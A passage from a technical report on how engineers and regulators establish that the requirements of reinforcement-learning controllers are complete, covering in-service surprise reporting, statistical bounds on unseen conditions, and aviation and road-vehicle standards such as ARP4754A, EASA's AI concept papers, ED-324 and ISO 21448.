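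Monitoring is most useful when an assumption sometimes fails without causing harm. An aircraft that takes nine seconds to settle on a long, dry runway will stop safely, perhaps without anyone on board noticing the delay. A monitor on landing-gear contact would record it, and an engineer could ask what would happen on a short, wet runway.

Sherry and colleagues propose running a simulation alongside the real system, even after certification. The simulation would start from a snapshot of the current weather, traffic and equipment, and search for rare combinations that the design does not cover.

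A monitor can check only assumptions that somebody wrote down, so people also need a way to report surprises. In the spacecraft teams' "Incident/Surprise/Anomaly" reports, the operator described the event, an analyst investigated it, and someone later recorded the corrective action. Operators wrote a report whenever the system's behaviour differed from what they expected, even if there was no defect, so the reports also showed where requirements differed from users' expectations. They recorded near misses too. In six cases, a protective mode had dealt with an anomaly, and the team still added a requirement to prevent a recurrence.

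Most surprises did not lead to a new software requirement. The other 145 critical reports led to changes in procedures, ground software, documentation and the like. A procedure may be the right answer, but it adds an expectation about people's behaviour, which belongs among the domain assumptions. The stall accidents illustrate the risk of relying on such expectations. Sherry and Mauro (2014), in *Controlled Flight into Stall (CFIS)*, found that the design relied on the crew to monitor the aircraft's deceleration and intervene. Their later paper adds that the flight deck lacked the information and noticeable cues that pilots needed to do so.

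For a DRL controller, the analyst has to find the cause of each surprise in operation, just as for an unwanted simulation run. Stakeholders have to confirm any new requirement. Developers then have to check whether the reward function agrees with the requirement and whether the simulator can produce the situation that prompted it.

Adding a new requirement to a learned controller is harder than adding one to conventional software. The new spacecraft requirements were low-level and mainly affected individual components, whereas retraining a policy to satisfy one new requirement can alter its behaviour anywhere, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Where possible, it is safer to put the new requirement on a guard or another conventional part of the system and leave the policy unchanged.

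### What a record without surprises is worth

Suppose each mission has probability p of meeting a new kind of condition, one that the specification's authors never considered. If missions are independent, the probability that n missions in a row meet none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a controller completes n missions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability per mission, p, is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 missions without a failure, the bound is 0.3% per mission. The actual probability may be far lower, but the record is not enough evidence to establish that.

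A count of missions without surprises has to begin at a point chosen in advance. If a team has a surprise on mission 400 and then counts only the 600 surprise-free missions that follow, it has chosen the starting point to suit the result.

Usually, the log does contain some surprises. The Good–Turing estimate uses them to calculate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind:

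probability of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

If a log records the most unusual condition met on each of 1,000 missions, and 12 kinds of condition appear only once, the estimated probability that the next mission's condition will be of a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This works because any logged mission can be treated as the newest. Its condition would be new to the other 999 missions only if its kind appears once in the whole log, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 missions. The count of 12 is partly luck, so a plausible range for the probability is about 0.6% to 2%.

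The estimate is zero if no kind appears exactly once, but new conditions are still possible. The estimate also depends on how a kind is defined. Windshear, tailwind, a banked touchdown and a wet runway were all familiar before Warsaw. That landing would have added nothing new to a log that recorded each condition separately, but it might have been unique in a log of combinations. Recording detailed combinations would also make many ordinary landings look new.

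Neither figure is close to the rates engineers want for catastrophic failures. The National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* quotes George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who says that 95% or 97% performance may satisfy machine-learning researchers but is not enough for safety-critical systems. Lab Manager reports that he puts the error rate wanted in those systems at 10⁻⁹. Lowering the 3/n bound to one in a billion per mission would take three billion clean missions, or more than 8,000 years for a fleet completing 1,000 a day. The smallest nonzero Good–Turing estimate is 1/n, so a nonzero estimate that low would need at least a billion observations.

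A new condition does not necessarily end in catastrophe, because the controller may handle it well by luck or a guard may intervene. But with a bound of 0.3% on new conditions, an applicant claiming a catastrophe rate of one in a billion would have to show that at most one new condition in three million ends in catastrophe. That evidence would have to come from the guard's design and the hazard analysis, because the mission count does not provide it.

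Both figures also assume that future missions resemble past ones. If 1,000 delivery missions took place on 20 days, and each day's missions shared the same weather, the record is closer to 20 independent observations of weather than to 1,000. The upper bound on the chance of meeting a new kind of weather on a given day is then about 3/20, or 15%.

When the environment changes, the old record may not apply at all. The first Ariane 5 rocket used navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4, but its different trajectory produced a value too large for the software to convert, and the rocket was lost. Ariane 4's successful flights had provided no evidence about how the software would behave on that trajectory. Even a small share of new conditions can account for most of the bound. If 1% of future deliveries go to a site that nobody has studied, the bound for all deliveries rises from 0.3% to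 about 1.3%, because every delivery there could encounter something new.

Retraining can have a similar effect even at the same site, because the new policy may take different routes and encounter conditions that the old one always avoided. Developers should restart the count after retraining unless they can show that the old record still applies.

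## What aviation and road-vehicle authorities ask for

An authority usually has to approve a controller before the controller has an operating record, so regulators and standards bodies set out in advance what evidence they expect. For conventional aircraft systems, they already expect evidence of a property very close to Intent. For learned controllers, most of the aviation guidance is still in draft, and much of it does not cover reinforcement learning.

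### Requirements for conventional aircraft systems

ARP4754A, SAE International's guideline for developing aircraft systems, defines validation as determining that a product's requirements are correct and complete. The guideline also covers assumptions, which developers have to justify. The recommended effort depends on the design assurance level:

| Level | Validation that ARP4754A recommends |
|---|---|
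| A and B | Tracing requirements to their source, engineering review, and analysis, modelling or testing, with a check by someone independent of the author |
| C | Similar records, but fewer methods of checking and no independence |
| D | Whatever the applicant and the authority negotiate |
| E | None |

For a DRL controller on a small uncrewed aircraft at level D, the evidence of Intent could therefore be a matter of negotiation.

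DO-178C, the aviation software standard, takes the system requirements as given. It requires reviewers to check that the software requirements comply with them and are accurate and consistent. These checks apply at levels A to D, and at levels A and B someone independent has to make them.

DO-178C provides one indirect way to find missing requirements. At levels A to C, engineers run tests based on the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may perform a function that nobody recorded. This check is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all of its code. An unrecorded behaviour is in the weights rather than in a separate block of code that engineers could notice.

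In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of systems that learn from data "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

### Which drafts admit reinforcement learning

EASA publishes concept papers as non-binding guidance and is separately preparing binding rules. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

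| Document | Latest status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Not covered |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft published in June 2026, comments due by 12 August | Covered |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September | Left for later |
| ED-324/ARP6983, Issue 1 | Draft, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026 | Left for Issue 2 |

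EASA (2026) wrote that Proposed Issue 03 addresses "additional AI techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI". It also covers Level 3 systems, which can operate with little or no human intervention during operation. The rule proposal is narrower, covering supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Both the learning method and the autonomy of a DRL controller that flies an aircraft without human supervision put it outside that proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

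Some of EASA's objectives directly concern Intent. Issue 02 requires applicants to identify the end users, their goals and the tasks they will perform with the system, and to record operational limitations and assumptions. This would produce only a partial list of stakeholders to consult, because not all stakeholders are end users. The operator who fetches a damaged delivery vehicle might count as an end user, but a passer-by would not.

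EASA's conference paper suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including what the system should not be used for, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The last question is about the kind of assumption that proved wrong in the 737 MAX accidents. None of the questions is directly about how the applicant knows that the requirements match what stakeholders need, though a regulator could raise this when asking about validation.

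The industry standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE (2026) still lists it as under development in its annual report for 2025, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives the new target of 31 December. The group also plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on reinforcement learning and the gaps it would expose in the standard.

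Under the August 2025 draft, which is limited to supervised learning up to level C, developers would still set requirements at the system level, and the existing standards for that level would not change. Evidence that the requirements are complete would therefore still come mainly from following ARP4754A. But Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that ARP4754 has gaps for systems that use machine learning, and that developers may need ARP6983 to fill them. If each document depends on the other for finding missing requirements, developers could follow both and still miss one.

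SAE International and EUROCAE also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This makes the thresholds part of the question of Intent, because a network can meet every threshold and still be unsafe if one is too low or missing, as with the distance from the centre line in the runway-alignment examples. The first issue does not cover human factors, so assumptions about how pilots will respond would need support from elsewhere.

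### Approval one project at a time

The first principle in the FAA's roadmap is to use existing aviation safety requirements and introduce AI within that system. When a project raises a question that the existing material does not settle, the FAA can write an issue paper that records the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the resolution. Issue papers often contain commercial information and are not normally public, so the next applicant may learn little from them about what evidence was enough.

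European and British regulators have a similar tool, the special condition, which adds requirements for a design that the ordinary rules do not adequately cover. The UK CAA has one for machine-learning systems, because it judges two paragraphs on systems in the specifications for small aeroplanes to be inadequate for this technology. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) is more cautious. It finds that AI differs from traditional software especially in low-level requirements and their verification, and that the authority cannot yet prescribe how to resolve these differences "without architectural mitigation", such as a guard around the learned component.

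Before EASA published Proposed Issue 03, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology concluded that the regulations offered no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning in air transport operations. They proposed new certification requirements for it. The EASA draft only partly fills this gap, because a concept paper is not an accepted means of compliance.

The FAA has funded research on the Overarching Properties, but it has not adopted them as policy or approved them as a substitute for ARP4754A or DO-178C. An applicant may still propose them, since the FAA's guidance generally allows other means of compliance. The applicant would then have to persuade the authority both that the argument is sound and that this form of argument is acceptable.

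### Describing where a learned component will work

EASA relies heavily on a description of the conditions in which a system must work. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. Since engineers cannot trace a network's output to a requirement, they can instead check whether the network was operating inside its declared limits.

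EASA does not prescribe how to write the description, so Werner and colleagues developed a method with five steps:

1. Write a concept of operations, which covers the users, their tasks and typical scenarios, including some outside the conditions the system is designed for.
2. Turn it into an operational domain, a table of the conditions in which the whole system must work.
3. Divide the system into functions and mark the learned ones.
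4. Derive an operational design domain for each learned component.
5. Use that domain to help choose the component's inputs and architecture.

They applied it to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system modelled on ACAS X that uses neural networks to compress the large tables of advice. Each row of the operational domain includes or excludes a condition:

| Condition | Included or excluded | Value |
|---|---|---|
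| Altitude | Included | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Any |
| Density of other aircraft | Included | Up to 0.06 per square nautical mile |
| Vertical speed | Included | Up to 5,000 feet per minute, up or down |
| Pilot | Included | On board or remote |

The fourth step refines the description. For the component that gives vertical advice, Werner and colleagues dropped geographical position and replaced each aircraft's altitude with the difference between the two altitudes, because that is what the component uses. They use the maximum vertical speed and the time until the aircraft meet to calculate the largest difference the data must cover. For example, if one aircraft climbs and the other descends towards it, each at 5,000 feet per minute, and the system looks 30 seconds ahead, the data must cover differences of up to 5,000 feet.

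The component's table has two extra columns. One records the sensor that supplies each value. The other records how the values are distributed, because a network's measured performance carries over to service only if the data there is similar. This second column would be harder to fill in for a DRL controller, because the controller's own actions affect the distributions, and developers would have to revise them whenever they retrained the policy.

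Werner and colleagues report that their method produced a finer domain than others had defined for collision avoidance. A domain can be more detailed than others and still omit something important. Under their rules, developers assume that any attribute missing from the system-level table has no effect on the system, and they must validate that assumption. The PYCASX table lists the type of pilot but not the pilot's response time. Yet under the concept of operations, pilots decide whether an advisory is safe before they follow it, and a delay of a few seconds can matter in a near collision.

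Separate ranges also give little information about combinations. The system must work with every combination of the included values, so the table covers an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with zero airspeed, which is impossible in normal flight. It also covers two fast aircraft converging slowly, the situation in which independent analysts found near collisions with ACAS X, but no row identifies this case. The table includes every latitude and longitude on Earth, although the concept of operations places the system in European airspace. The method calls for a check that the two documents agree, and the latitude and longitude row should have failed that check.

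Even a perfect table of conditions would not establish Intent, because it does not specify what the system should do under those conditions. At the maximum density, about 75 aircraft could be within 20 nautical miles, so the domain includes encounters with several aircraft. PYCASX gives the strongest advisory when the advisories for different aircraft do not conflict. The requirements have to specify what the pilot should receive when the advisories conflict.

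In the final check on the domain, experts review the operating parameters for correctness and completeness. This is EASA's anticipated means of compliance, and Werner and colleagues add comparisons with relevant standards and other data sets. Expert review is sensible, but the experiments on requirements inspection suggest that one panel will miss a good deal. Comparison with outside data helps because it can reveal a condition that nobody on the panel considered.

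### Hazards without a malfunction in road vehicles

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, while in Europe an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Regulators and courts may treat the ISO standards that carmakers follow as good practice, but the standards are not law.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. It attributes them to an insufficient specification or to insufficient performance, such as a camera that cannot recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Either can remain harmless until a triggering condition occurs. In the Las Vegas shuttle collision, as Sherry and colleagues interpret it, the reversing truck would be the trigger that exposed an insufficient specification.

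The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| Scenarios | What developers do about them |
|---|---|
| Known and not hazardous | Confirm that they are safe |
| Known and hazardous | Improve the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown and hazardous | Search for them, and show that the risk from those not found is acceptable |
| Unknown and not hazardous | Nothing specific, though the search will reveal some of them |

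Developers aim to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown. When they discover an unknown one, it becomes known, and they can add a requirement to deal with it. The 1993 landing at Warsaw would have moved from the unknown group to the known one if such a standard had applied to aircraft.

ISO 21448 is narrower than Intent in one respect, because it covers only gaps that can cause harm. It would not cover a delivery vehicle's wasting energy on long detours, for example. But the standard assumes that some hazardous scenarios will remain unknown at release, so developers have to estimate the risk from them and keep watching for them in service. Like any operating record, those estimates apply only to driving that resembles the driving sampled.

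ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI. The consultancy exida (2025) lists clauses on deriving safety requirements for the AI system, assurance arguments, data, safety analysis, verification and validation, and measures during operation. The worked example in BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) also includes a stage for defining the safety requirements allocated to the AI system. The clause headings do not restrict the type of learning, so they do not obviously exclude a DRL controller. However, they include data but not reward functions or simulators, so developers have to work out much of the evidence for a DRL controller themselves.

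### What counts as enough

In aviation, requirements count as validated once the applicant has completed the agreed activities with the rigour required for the development assurance level. There are numerical targets for failures, but none for the probability that a requirement is missing. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 requires developers to have a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and to argue that their product meets it.

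An assessor can easily confirm that an independent reviewer signed the requirements for a level A aviation system, but the reviewer may have missed the same need as the author. The 737 MAX assessments relied on assumptions about pilots that the guidance allowed. The road-vehicle approach, estimating unknown risk, addresses the right question, but developers can make the estimate look favourable by testing where surprises are rare. For a DRL controller, the aviation activities are the better foundation because an outsider can check whether they took place. The search for unknown scenarios is still needed as a supplement, because reviewing the record can't reveal how much is missing from it.

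An authority can also choose between prescribing objectives for everyone and accepting an argument written for one product. Prescribed objectives are predictable for applicants and reduce the influence of persuasive writing. They also preserve lessons from earlier projects, and an authority with few AI specialists can apply them consistently. SAE International and EUROCAE present their draft's narrow scope as a safeguard against the uncertainty of new technology.

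But nobody can prescribe good objectives for a technology until they have seen how it fails. An applicant following objectives written for supervised learning would examine labels and data sets, and could leave a faulty reward function unexamined. A product-specific argument can cover the reward function, the simulator and the guard directly, but it takes more work to assess, and two authorities might disagree about the same argument.

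No accepted set of objectives yet covers a DRL controller in a safety-critical aviation role, so applicants have little choice but to consult the authority. EASA recommends that authorities hold early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants to avoid late surprises. For these controllers, the best time is before training, when both sides can still change the requirements, the reward function and the planned evidence without retraining the policy.
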